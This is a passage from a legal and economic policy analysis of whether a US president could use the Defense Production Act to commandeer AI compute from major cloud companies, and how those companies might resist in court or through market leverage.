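Congress may also narrow the temporary powers. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would let the president use the priority and allocation powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no matching Senate bill by mid-August. The emergency requirement would be a weak limit, because the president declares national emergencies himself. An amendment to the defense bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would matter more for a national project. It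 would limit the president's control over the civilian distribution of any material to one year, with one possible extension of 180 days.

### What the act lets a president order

The main powers are in section 101, available on govinfo, the government's publishing site. The president can require companies to accept government contracts they are capable of performing, and to perform them ahead of all others. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner and on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. AI chips are plausibly materials, computing time is a service, and data centers are facilities.

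Presidents have delegated most of this authority to cabinet departments, and the Commerce Department's rules would probably govern compute. Under those rules, a company may normally refuse a priority order for a service it doesn't perform, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Meta has the best grounds for refusing because it has used its chips for itself, while Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet sell computing time. Meta would lose those grounds if it started selling spare capacity. The department can override these exceptions.

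Its allocation rules are stricter. Officials should allocate only when priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would badly disrupt the economy, and they should share the burden fairly among suppliers. An order that took chips from five trailing companies and gave them to the leader, as in *AI 2027*, would be hard to reconcile with the fairness requirement. The administration could rewrite the rules before issuing such an order, and the DPA exempts it from the usual rulemaking procedure.

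The president must make two findings before he uses these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market:

- The material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense.
- Defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal civilian distribution enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

The Congressional Research Service's August overview describes these findings as a condition for all the priority and allocation powers. The statute requires them in fewer cases. An order for a tenth of one company's capacity would probably not need them, though one covering half the industry's large clusters probably would. Government lawyers could reply that the limit covers only materials and that the order allocates a service. A careful president would make the findings anyway, since the shortage of AI chips is easy to document.

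The act's criminal penalties matter mainly to executives, who could face prison. The government can also ask a district court to order compliance. A company that defied that order would be in contempt of court, and the judge could raise its fines every day until it obeyed.

The DPA doesn't expressly bar courts from reviewing orders under its priority and allocation powers, though it does bar review of the president's decisions to block foreign investments. The companies would still have trouble disputing the president's judgment about what defense requires. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closing of a naval shipyard, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot review how a president uses discretion that a statute gives him. But under *Loper Bright* (2024), judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, including how far the power extends. A company would therefore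 do better to argue that the DPA doesn't authorize this sort of order than to argue that the country doesn't need the compute.

### Who would sue, and in which court

The company would sue the Secretary of Commerce or of Defense, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis of most challenges to federal agencies, does not cover the president. It could file in federal court in Washington, D.C., or near its headquarters, in Seattle for Microsoft and Amazon or in Northern California for Alphabet and Meta.

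Each company would probably need to join a suit to benefit from it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that district judges generally cannot issue injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the case. If only Amazon sued and won an injunction, the government could keep taking Microsoft's chips. The Administrative Procedure Act may still let a judge set aside an order for everyone, but the government disputes this.

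The Court of Federal Claims, a separate court in Washington, hears claims against the government for large sums. A company generally cannot start a claim there while it has a suit over the same facts in another court. It would have to plan the order of its cases, or ask for an injunction first and payment later. It has six years to claim payment, so waiting would delay any payment more than reduce it.

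Customers would be in a weaker position. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output during the First World War, and a customer lost a profitable contract for some of that steel. The Supreme Court denied the customer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A bank or startup that lost its Azure capacity would probably be denied compensation for the same reason.

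### How each demand would fare

| Demand | The companies' best claim | The government's best answer | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid priority order | The price, the scope, or a service the company doesn't sell | The statute's plain wording, and the payment | The government wins |
| Allocation of a large share | The power has never reached this far | The act lets the president set any conditions | Uncertain |
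| Forced sale to another lab | Congress let the power to requisition property expire | Allocation includes deciding who gets materials | The companies probably win |
| Forced merger of labs | No law authorizes it | National security, or a new law | The companies very probably win |
| Public ownership through a stock tax | The tax is unconstitutional | Congress has broad power to tax | Depends on the law's wording |

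The last demand, a 50 percent levy on the companies' stock, would be an act of Congress, so arguments about the DPA would not apply. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which is impractical for a tax on a few companies. The companies would argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, and the government would argue that it is a tax on doing business. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a tax like it.

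### Whether the statute reaches that far

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), analyzes these questions in response to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026. It finds that the strength of the government's legal case depends on what it demands. The government's power to demand priority access to an existing product is well established, and agencies regularly use it for defense purchases, including software. A demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from that.

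The broader powers have little history behind them. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security think they can make a company accept contracts for things it does not normally produce. Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power.

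Much of the dispute would be about how to describe the demand. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model without contract terms against its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Officials could argue that this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could argue that it had never sold such a product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation wording arguably favors the government. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer he quotes, thought neither side had "a slam dunk".

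The government's case for compute would be stronger than its case against Anthropic, since one hour on a Microsoft server is much like another. The case would be weaker if the project needed something the companies don't sell. If officials told Google to rewrite OpenAI's software to run on Google's TPUs, Google could say that it offers no such service. When the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, it relied on the All Writs Act, an old law on court orders, and a magistrate judge in New York refused the request. Rozenshtein notes that the DPA would give the government a stronger legal basis, because it expressly allows compulsion.

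The companies would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts want clear wording from Congress before accepting a government claim to vast economic power. As Rozenshtein points out, the Supreme Court had recently used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress plainly meant the DPA for directing the economy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has also argued that the Court has not traditionally applied the doctrine to national security. The doctrine would help the companies little against an order for a tenth of Amazon's capacity, but much more against one that reorganized the entire AI industry under a power designed for allocating metals.

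The Defense Production Act's history helps the companies against a forced sale. The 1950 law had a title on requisitioning property, and Congress added a power to condemn property in 1951. That title expired on June 30, 1953, according to a note in govinfo's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The government could argue that its power to allocate materials lets it choose who gets them, as it did when it rationed copper and aluminum during the Korean War. But that rationing mostly controlled what producers sold and what manufacturers could buy. Taking installed chips from a company that is using them looks much more like the expired power to requisition property.

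One seizure law survives, the draft law of 1948. It lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a defense order, but only for goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic weapons program. A project run by a commercial lab would not easily meet that condition, though a military cluster might.

An order to merge labs would have the weakest legal basis of any a president could issue alone. The priority power does not let him combine two businesses, and it expressly excludes employment contracts, so he could not order researchers to work for the project. The act's provision for voluntary agreements would be a safer route. Trump used it in June 2026 to bring weapons makers together during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Pentagon official responsible had been working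 on an agreement since around September. But companies can decline to join, and about nine months would be a long time for a government that thought superintelligence was close.

### Whether the president could act on his own authority

If the DPA did not cover an order, the government would argue that the president's constitutional powers authorized it. The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). On April 8, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies went to court within hours. A district judge ruled for them on April 29, an appeals court suspended his ruling the next day, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three on June 2.

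The standard test of presidential power comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. When Congress has been silent, he acts in a "zone of twilight" where the two may share authority and the result depends on circumstances. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the Constitution gives him power that Congress cannot limit.

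A paid priority order belongs in Jackson's strongest category. A forced merger probably belongs in the weakest, since Congress has provided a voluntary procedure for cooperation among competitors. A forced sale is harder to place because Congress let the requisition power expire. The government could argue that this left the question open, and the companies would answer that Congress had considered the power and withdrawn it.

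*Youngstown* is especially close to a compute dispute because the DPA was already in force. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion noted that Truman had not used the act's own procedure for acquiring property, which the government had called too slow for the crisis. A president in 2027 would have an even weaker position, because that procedure no longer exists. The president could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which let the president suspend private claims against Iran after the hostage crisis. But the Court found in that case that Congress had long accepted such settlements, and Congress has no similar history of accepting seizures of computers.

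### Property, procedure and speech

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a dispute over a raisin reserve, the Supreme Court confirmed that this protects movable goods as fully as land, so the government would clearly owe compensation if it took title to chips. The case would be closer if Amazon kept its chips but could not choose any of its customers. Either way, courts rarely block a taking if the owner can seek payment afterward, so the claim would help the companies get money but would seldom let them keep the chips.

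A nominal price could also be open to challenge under the statute. Under one of its permanent sections, the act cannot be read to allow wage or price controls without a joint resolution of Congress. The companies could argue that an order to sell at a fraction of the market price is such a control. The government would reply that it was setting the terms of one purchase.

Due process usually requires notice and a hearing before the government takes property, but in an emergency courts accept a hearing soon afterward. The best DPA precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), in which a Chinese-owned firm challenged President Obama's order to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court of appeals in Washington could not review his judgment about the danger, but it held that the firm should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. A similar win would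 give the companies a better hearing and perhaps some delay. The government could still issue the order again after going through the required process.

Free speech would be a weak defense against an order to share raw computing power. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized some choices about what a feed shows as protected expression. An order for half of Meta's chips would not tell it what to recommend, though Meta could argue that its recommender systems need them. The defense would be stronger in a merger, where the government might decide what a lab's model says. Rozenshtein thinks forced retraining would raise serious First Amendment questions, because a company might have to build a model that expresses values it rejects.

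Judges are also cautious about national security. Officials can show a judge classified evidence that the companies' lawyers never see, and few judges want to be responsible for a military failure. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that could shut down a platform with 170 million American users, giving weight to the government's fears about China. But Congress had passed that law, whereas in the steel and tariff cases the Court ruled against presidents because Congress had not given them the power they claimed. The companies' best chance is to keep the argument on whether Congress authorized the mandate and accept the government's account of the danger.

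### Stopping the order before trial

A preliminary injunction suspends an order until the court decides the case. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must persuade the judge of four things:

- It will probably win the case.
- It will probably suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair.
- That harm outweighs the harm an injunction would do to the government.
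- An injunction would serve the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, judges usually consider the balance of hardships and the public interest together. In *Winter*, also a national security case, environmental groups had won limits on Navy sonar training to protect whales, and the Supreme Court lifted them because senior officers had testified that the training was essential. A company asking to keep its chips out of a project that the president called vital would face the same difficulty.

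Judges do not usually suspend an order to prevent harm that money can repair. If the government paid market rent for a tenth of a company's capacity, the judge would probably refuse a suspension for that reason alone. A company that had to give up half its capacity would lose customers and its reputation for reliability, and those losses are harder to value in money. A merger would do the most lasting harm, because a rival's engineers cannot unlearn a model's design after copying the weights, and researchers who quit during a merger may never return. The companies therefore have both their best legal argument and their best case for urgency against a merger.

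The federal courts on the West Coast use a slightly easier test. A company there can win by raising "serious questions" about the order's legality if the balance of hardship tips sharply in its favor and it meets the other requirements.

Rozenshtein also expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The order lasts 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it once for another 14. A ruling on a preliminary injunction would probably take two weeks to three months.

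### Appeals, and a change of law

The losing side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. If the companies won, the government would ask the appeals court and then the Supreme Court to keep the mandate in force during the appeal. In 2025 the Supreme Court granted most of the administration's emergency requests of this kind.

The companies could win in court and still have to comply while the case is pending, as importers did in the tariff case. A trade court ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs on May 28, 2025, but an appeals court suspended the ruling a day later, and the government kept collecting the tariffs until the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026. The importers won in every court that decided the legal question, but they paid the tariffs for almost nine months after the first ruling. The 1952 steel seizure case took only 55 days from seizure to final judgment,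 but the government held the mills for nearly all of that time.

A compute case could follow either timetable. The Supreme Court would probably rule quickly if the project were large and the public were frightened. Even in 55 days, though, the project could complete a big training run, and the resulting model would still exist if the companies then won.

Even if the companies won in court, Congress could change the law. jhallard, who says he is not offering legal analysis, assumes that a determined government can do this, so the DPA's present wording matters less than it seems. He is right that a court could not protect the companies from every new statute. But a new statute would take time and need votes in Congress, which the companies are best placed to block. His argument is strongest after a public catastrophe, when Congress might act faster and the companies might find it harder to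 block the votes.

### What the companies' earlier cases show

The four companies can afford any lawsuit, so their litigation record is mainly useful for judging how long they will fight and how they benefit from delay.

**Amazon and the JEDI contract.** In October 2019 the Pentagon awarded Microsoft JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon sued in the Court of Federal Claims on November 22, alleging that Trump's hostility toward Jeff Bezos had influenced the decision. A judge halted the work 83 days later, on February 13, 2020, and required Amazon to put up $42 million in case the injunction proved wrong. She based the injunction only on a probable mistake in how the Pentagon had compared prices. The Pentagon reviewed the award and chose Microsoft again in September 2020. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss the claims of bias, and in July the Pentagon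 canceled the contract.

Amazon therefore stopped a major defense project for 17 months, against a president who disliked its founder, without proving its main allegation. But the Pentagon had not claimed an emergency and could keep using its older systems in the meantime. The judge also had special authority over contract awards. Amazon was asking her to leave things as they were, while a company fighting a pooling order might be asking a judge to remove a running project from its computers.

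**Microsoft and the emails in Ireland.** In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to hand over messages it stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not reach them. It lost twice in the district court and accepted a finding of contempt so that it could appeal. In July 2016 it won on appeal. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. In March Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data abroad, and the Court dismissed the case in April.

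For more than four years, Microsoft refused to give the government the emails from a single customer account. It also supported the law that ended the case, which gave it a way to object when an order conflicted with foreign law. The case is good evidence that Microsoft will fight for a principle its foreign customers rely on, and that it will settle for clear rules. It is poor evidence of how Microsoft would respond in an emergency, because the courts let it keep the data while it appealed, whereas an order to pool compute would more likely apply from the first day.

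**The antitrust cases.** Since 2020 Google, Meta and Amazon have all had to defend their core businesses against federal antitrust suits.

| Case | Filed | First ruling on the main question | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, search | October 2020 | Against Google, August 2024 | Both sides appealing the remedies of September 2025 |
| Google, advertising technology | January 2023 | Against Google, April 2025 | Waiting for the judge to choose remedies |
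| Meta, Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | For Meta, November 2025 | Government appealing |
| Amazon, online retail | September 2023 | None | Trial scheduled for February 2027 |

Google lost both of its cases, but it kept its search business intact for nearly five years before the judge set remedies. He then refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Meta won at trial and kept Instagram. These cases show that the companies can run several huge lawsuits at once.

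The delay in those cases is weak evidence of how a mandate would fare. The government was the plaintiff and had to prove its case before it could change anything, so each year of litigation benefited the companies. Under a DPA order the government acts first, so delay would benefit the project. Long litigation would help the companies only if they won an injunction in the first weeks. Without one, they would mostly be arguing about payment.

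### Why a company might not sue

The government can punish a company for suing without mentioning the lawsuit, because it buys cloud services, issues export licenses for chips, reviews mergers, and decides how hard to press the antitrust cases. Google could lose more from a harsher remedy in its advertising case than from a few months of paid priority orders. Google's lawyers could also use a settlement of that case in negotiations.

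Large firms were cautious about challenging the tariffs, although the tariffs cost them billions of dollars. The first successful challenges came from a group of states and from small importers, including a wine business and a maker of educational toys. Costco sued in late 2025, after the Supreme Court had heard the case, mostly to protect its right to refunds. The big companies benefited from the ruling without leading the fight. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could likewise leave the first suit to a smaller cloud company or a trade association such as NetChoice. An association can seek an injunction on behalf of its members, but it usually cannot recover their money.

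Rozenshtein quotes Baker's related point about the DPA, that officials can get what they want "through consultation without invoking the law" merely because a power exists. An uncertain statute therefore helps the government as long as nobody tests it in court. By the time the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic had to decide alone whether to fight. It later sued the Pentagon, a case covered below with other recent disputes.

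The dispute over JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, is the best evidence that a company can sue the government without ruining the relationship. Amazon accused Trump of corrupting the contract while he was president, and in December 2022 it won a share of the replacement, worth up to $9 billion across four suppliers. By then, though, Trump had left office and the Pentagon wanted several suppliers. A company that sued in early 2027 would face about two more years of his presidency.

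The companies would be safer suing together, since the government would find it difficult to punish all its main cloud suppliers at once, but their differing interests would probably prevent a joint suit. The company hosting the favored lab would have little reason to join, and Microsoft and Amazon might prefer to negotiate to become the host. If an order came with payment, the companies would most likely comply and then argue privately about the price. Meta is the most likely of the four to sue early over a merger, because it has the least federal cloud business to lose and expects no rent from one. Alphabet would have as much reason to protect DeepMind, but it had more to fear from the Justice Department, with two Google antitrust cases unresolved in early 2026.

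## Weighing the companies' practical leverage against the government's

If the companies comply with an order and argue privately about its terms, the result depends on what each side can do to the other outside court. The companies run the machines, decide how much to invest and host much of the government's own computing. The government controls licenses, tariffs and prosecutions, and it can pay the companies. Most of the evidence below comes from related cases, so the predictions are inferences.

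### Structural power

Structural power is the influence a firm has, even without lobbying, because governments depend on its investment and services. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He argued that in a market economy, private managers decide how many people have jobs, what gets built and where, but voters blame officials when those decisions turn out badly. A government can forbid a company to do something, but it usually can't order the company to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Business therefore gets much of what it wants without asking, which Lindblom called its "privileged position".

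The older view, which The Public Interest calls pluralism, treats business as one interest group among many, whose influence varies with public opinion, the economy and the skill of its rivals. A review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books sided with him, arguing that companies, unions and churches have never had equal influence. Critics answered that Lindblom exaggerated how much investment decisions matter to the economy and underestimated how well politicians can steer them.

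Another objection is that firms often cannot carry out the threat. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, applies Lindblom's idea to Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Tesla could have built elsewhere, but it cannot move a finished factory. The economist Raymond Vernon described this "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Governments courted foreign mining and oil companies, then raised their demands once the companies had committed their money.

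Data centers fit only part of Vernon's pattern. Companies can't move the chips they have already installed, but at recent growth rates, the chips in place on the day of an order would make up less than half of the world's compute a year later. A president can commandeer existing chips but still has to persuade someone to buy new ones.

The 2008 bank rescues are a useful test of whether large firms can refuse a government. That October, the US Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and pressed them to accept government capital. All nine accepted, though some said they didn't need it. In *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke argue that the large American banks couldn't defy their regulators because their future income depended on the American market. In Britain, HSBC, which earned most of its revenue abroad, refused to take part, and the government couldn't carry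 out its preferred plan to recapitalize the whole industry.

The four companies are closer to the American banks. According to recent annual reports, Amazon gets about two-thirds of its revenue from the United States, Microsoft and Alphabet get about half, and Meta gets about two-fifths from the United States and Canada. Their headquarters and most of their senior engineers and largest data centers are also in the United States. They could refuse a foreign government as HSBC refused Britain, but they can't leave the United States.

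### The work of running the chips

Large clusters fail often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. At the same failure rate per chip, a 100,000-chip run would stop about every half hour. Meta still kept the run productive more than 90 percent of the time because its software detected most failures and restarted the job automatically. A government that took the chips without the software and the people who maintain it would lose much of that efficiency.

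A training run splits one calculation among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results many times a minute. One slow link can delay all of them. Each company has designed its network differently. Google, for example, connects its TPUs with its own optical switches. Chips scattered among many small sites would be much less useful to a national project than the same number in one place.

Cloud companies would also have to move their customers off the pooled chips. An operator has to find each customer another machine, move or finish the running jobs, erase the data and reset the hardware. Some customers hold their own encryption keys, and some have contracts that fix where their data may be. This takes work, but the companies do parts of it every day. In 2022 Microsoft engineers described a scheduling system, Singularity, that can pause AI jobs and move them to other machines without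 any change to the customer's code. An official who knew about Singularity would have good reason to question a claim by Microsoft that clearing a cluster would take a year.

Staff are the hardest resource to commandeer because the DPA excludes employment contracts. During Apple's dispute with the FBI, the New York Times reported that some of the company's engineers might resign rather than write software to unlock an iPhone. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Employees have since lost some of this influence. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with Israel. Many engineers might also want to work on a national project, particularly if it had the best models and the most chips.

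### How slow compliance would look

The best precedent is Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement with the Justice Department, which required the company to document the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers, so that competitors could build compatible products. The court gave a committee of three technical experts access to the company's source code. The documents arrived late and full of errors, and in 2006 Microsoft started rewriting them. The court extended the five-year settlement until 2011. European regulators, who had demanded similar documents, fined Microsoft €280.5 million in 2006 for failing to supply them.

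Even with access to the code, outsiders could not easily tell reluctance from difficulty. Microsoft had hundreds of people documenting its protocols and said that nobody had ever done this on such a scale. A company slowing down a compute project could make a similar argument. It might hand over its oldest chips first, send every request to its lawyers for clarification, begin a long security review, or move its best engineers to other work. Each step would have an innocent explanation, and no one would need to order obstruction.

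If the pooled chips did useful work 70 percent of the time instead of 90 percent, the project would lose more than a fifth of its compute, even though the company had delivered every chip.

An overseer could look for this in several ways:

- **Compare with the company's own work.** Records from before the order would show how often jobs failed and how quickly engineers restarted them.
- **Run a standard test.** The same training job on pooled chips and on the company's remaining chips should take about the same time.
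- **Measure electricity.** An idle H100 draws a small fraction of its 700-watt maximum, so a low power bill would reveal unused chips.
- **Ask a competitor.** Google's engineers could judge whether Amazon's reasons for a delay were plausible, and they would have little reason to be generous.

The DPA would help the government get information from the companies. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company must accept or reject an ordinary priority order in writing within 15 working days, report any delay and keep its records for three years. The act also lets the president demand information from companies, a power the Biden administration used in 2023 to require AI developers to report their largest training runs.

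An overseer of pooled compute would need staff who can understand the records. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but many lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft then stopped using engineers in China for this work. The overseer might find more skilled staff at the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run some of the world's fastest supercomputers.

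Even a good overseer would find it hard to punish delay. The DPA's criminal penalties apply to willful violations, and a slow migration is seldom enough to prove intent. An order that set targets, such as a number of working chips by a fixed date, would be easier to enforce than one that asked for "cooperation". Delay would therefore work best in the first weeks, before officials had set targets or hired people who could check them.

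### How much growth depends on AI spending

The companies' investment is a larger source of structural power, but economists disagree about how much the economy depends on it. GDP measures only what a country produces at home, so imported parts do not add to it. In an example from The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*, an American-made truck that sells for $50,000 and contains $10,000 of foreign parts adds $40,000 to GDP. Computers and parts account for roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data center, and many of them come from factories in Asia.

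Estimates of AI's share of economic growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost nothing. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of the year to investment in information-processing equipment and software. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, put AI's share at about 39 percent over the first nine months, according to ColoradoBiz. Rubinton considers that figure probably the maximum. Over the same months, an analyst at Pantheon found that AI-related sectors contributed 0.3 of a percentage point to average growth of 2.5 percent, or about an eighth (Fortune, 2026). Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, put the contribution of AI investment for the year at "basically zero", according to Gizmodo.

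Most of the disagreement comes from imports and from what economists count as AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds up the growth contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracts net imports of computer equipment, scaled down to leave out consumer goods. The three Federal Reserve Board economists warn that there is no agreed way to identify AI investment and that their power category includes projects unrelated to AI.

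Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI spending added 0.73 of a percentage point to growth of 2.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total. In the last quarter of 2025 it added only 0.14 of a point, because net imports canceled 0.61 of the 0.75 that companies' spending would otherwise have contributed.

In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026), an economist at the bank ING, shows that the answer depends on what counts as AI investment. The broadest measure of technology investment accounted for 50 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers, software and data centers lowered the share to 44 percent, and subtracting net imports lowered it to 36 percent. He settles on about a third, since some of that spending has nothing to do with AI. Oxford Economics also arrives at a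 third, according to CNA's *October dive for AI-related shares tests broader US stock market's resilience* (2026), but its estimate includes some consumer spending from stock market gains. A third is the best current estimate for 2026, and it is probably a little high.

These figures measure the effect of rising investment. If the companies kept their spending flat, AI investment would stop adding to growth but would not shrink the economy. According to the Fed economists' numbers, first-quarter growth would then have been about 1.4 percent instead of 2.1 percent. Cutting spending would do more damage, though part of it would fall on foreign suppliers. By the same method, imports offset about two-fifths of AI's gross contribution in one quarter and four-fifths in the other.

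Other businesses might make up part of the shortfall. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that data centers are taking construction workers and other resources from the rest of the economy. Imports of all kinds subtracted 2.58 points from growth in the third quarter of 2026, when growth reached 4.3 percent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Knightley told reporters that cooler technology investment "wouldn't be a disaster" because it would reduce this drag.

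A fall in share prices could hurt sooner. On November 5, 2026, technology companies made up more than 35 percent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, according to CNA's *Tech set to still sway US stock market's course despite AI-driven swoon* (2026). That figure excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index puts in other sectors.

Rich households own most shares and spend more when share prices rise. Knightley estimates that stock gains since late 2022 have added about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44 percent of GDP. He assumes households spend a total of 1.5 cents of each dollar gained, spread over three and a half years. Economists usually treat such rates as spending per year, which would more than triple his figure. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) also implies a larger effect. It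 calculates that a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 over the second half of 2026 would keep household wealth flat for the year and take about two-thirds of a percentage point off GDP growth.

President Trump and his advisers have cited the higher estimates as proof that regulation must not hold AI back, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took them as a sign that the economy is dangerously dependent on AI. Structural power depends on what officials believe, so an exaggerated figure can protect the companies until the White House checks it.

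### Whether the companies could stop investing

A company that paused on its own would lose money while its competitors kept building. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay costs it $543 million, mostly in lost and postponed revenue. If the cost grows in proportion to size, a company that held back one gigawatt for a year would lose about $5.4 billion. It could also lose cloud customers for good. All four companies could pause together, but agreeing to limit output would be a crime under antitrust law.

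The companies would not need an agreement to invest less if the mandate itself made investment less attractive. Suppose a company saw a 10 percent chance that the government would take half the value of a new $10 billion data center without paying. The expected loss would be $500 million, about as much as a year's delay. Companies try hard to avoid such delays, but they do not stop building because of them. A company might build more abroad, however. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay moves the United States from near the top of the ranking to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. An expected loss of the same size could have a similar effect.

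Woll (2016) compared bank rescues across countries and found that the financial industry was most powerful when it collectively did nothing. Banks that made no joint offer left the government to stabilize the economy. The four companies could likewise each quietly approve fewer new sites, and no official could accuse them of making a threat. The parallel is imperfect because a banking collapse would have hurt everyone within days, whereas a government could wait months for new data centers.

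A spending cut is more believable than it was in 2025 because, by early November 2026, investors had begun to question whether AI returns would justify the borrowing. Some companies might have cut spending even without a mandate, and a mandate would let them blame the president. But investors treated a large cut by the hyperscalers as the main warning sign for the whole market, so the first company to announce one might see its shares fall.

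Markets would react within hours, and this is the companies' quickest source of pressure because a government order alone could set it off. After the midterm elections, fear of slower data center construction helped cause the technology sector's largest one-day fall in over six years. GDP would take several quarters to react, because companies have already ordered much of next year's equipment. Knightley expected the November selloff not to affect fourth-quarter investment but perhaps to slow investment later in 2027.

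Falling markets have led Trump to change course at least once. In April 2025 he announced new tariffs, and a week later, after stocks and government bonds had dropped sharply, he paused most of them for 90 days. But in November 2026 he announced new tariffs against 14 trading partners while the S&P 500 was heading for its worst November since 2008. A president who believed that superintelligence was close might well accept a bad month on the stock market to get it.

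### The government's dependence on their services

The Pentagon's shared cloud contract reduces the military's dependence on any one of its four suppliers. Dependence on a single supplier is greater in office software, where a 2021 study by the research firm Omdia put Microsoft's share of the US public sector market at about 85 percent. That figure may be too high, because NetChoice, whose members include Microsoft's competitors, commissioned the study.

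Software licenses can make it hard for federal agencies to switch cloud providers. In November 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that officials at five of the six agencies it reviewed had described restrictive license terms that raised their costs or limited their choice of provider. Some vendors, for example, charged more if an agency ran their software on a competitor's cloud.

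In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. A federal review board found in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul, but agencies kept using the service. This is good evidence that they would find it difficult to leave Microsoft over a dispute about AI chips.

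Interrupting these services would hurt the government almost immediately. A fault in an Amazon data center region in Virginia in October 2025 disrupted websites, banks and apps for about 15 hours. But no sensible company would cut off service deliberately. Standard federal contracts require the supplier to keep working during a dispute, and a company that switched off the Pentagon's email would risk prosecution and frighten its other customers.

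The government's dependence on the companies helps them mostly by limiting how it can punish them. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the DPA, it also threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", and that officials considered ending all federal agreements with it. The same label on Microsoft would disrupt the government and its contractors, because so many of them use Microsoft's software. Meta lacks this protection because few agencies depend on its services.

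### What the government can withhold or offer

Losing federal contracts would cost the companies relatively little. The Pentagon's cloud contract is worth at most $9 billion over several years, while AWS alone takes in about $150 billion a year. The government spends more than that on cloud services in total, but agencies would need months or years to move their systems.

In the Carnegie model, time is the most valuable thing a government can give or take away. Even a three-month delay costs the illustrative data center $178 million. But local councils, state agencies and utilities make most of the decisions about land and power, so a president can't simply order construction to stop everywhere. His influence may be growing as the companies generate their own electricity, which all four were due to promise at the White House in March 2026. To do so, they need air pollution permits and gas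 turbines, and a priority order could send the turbines to someone else.

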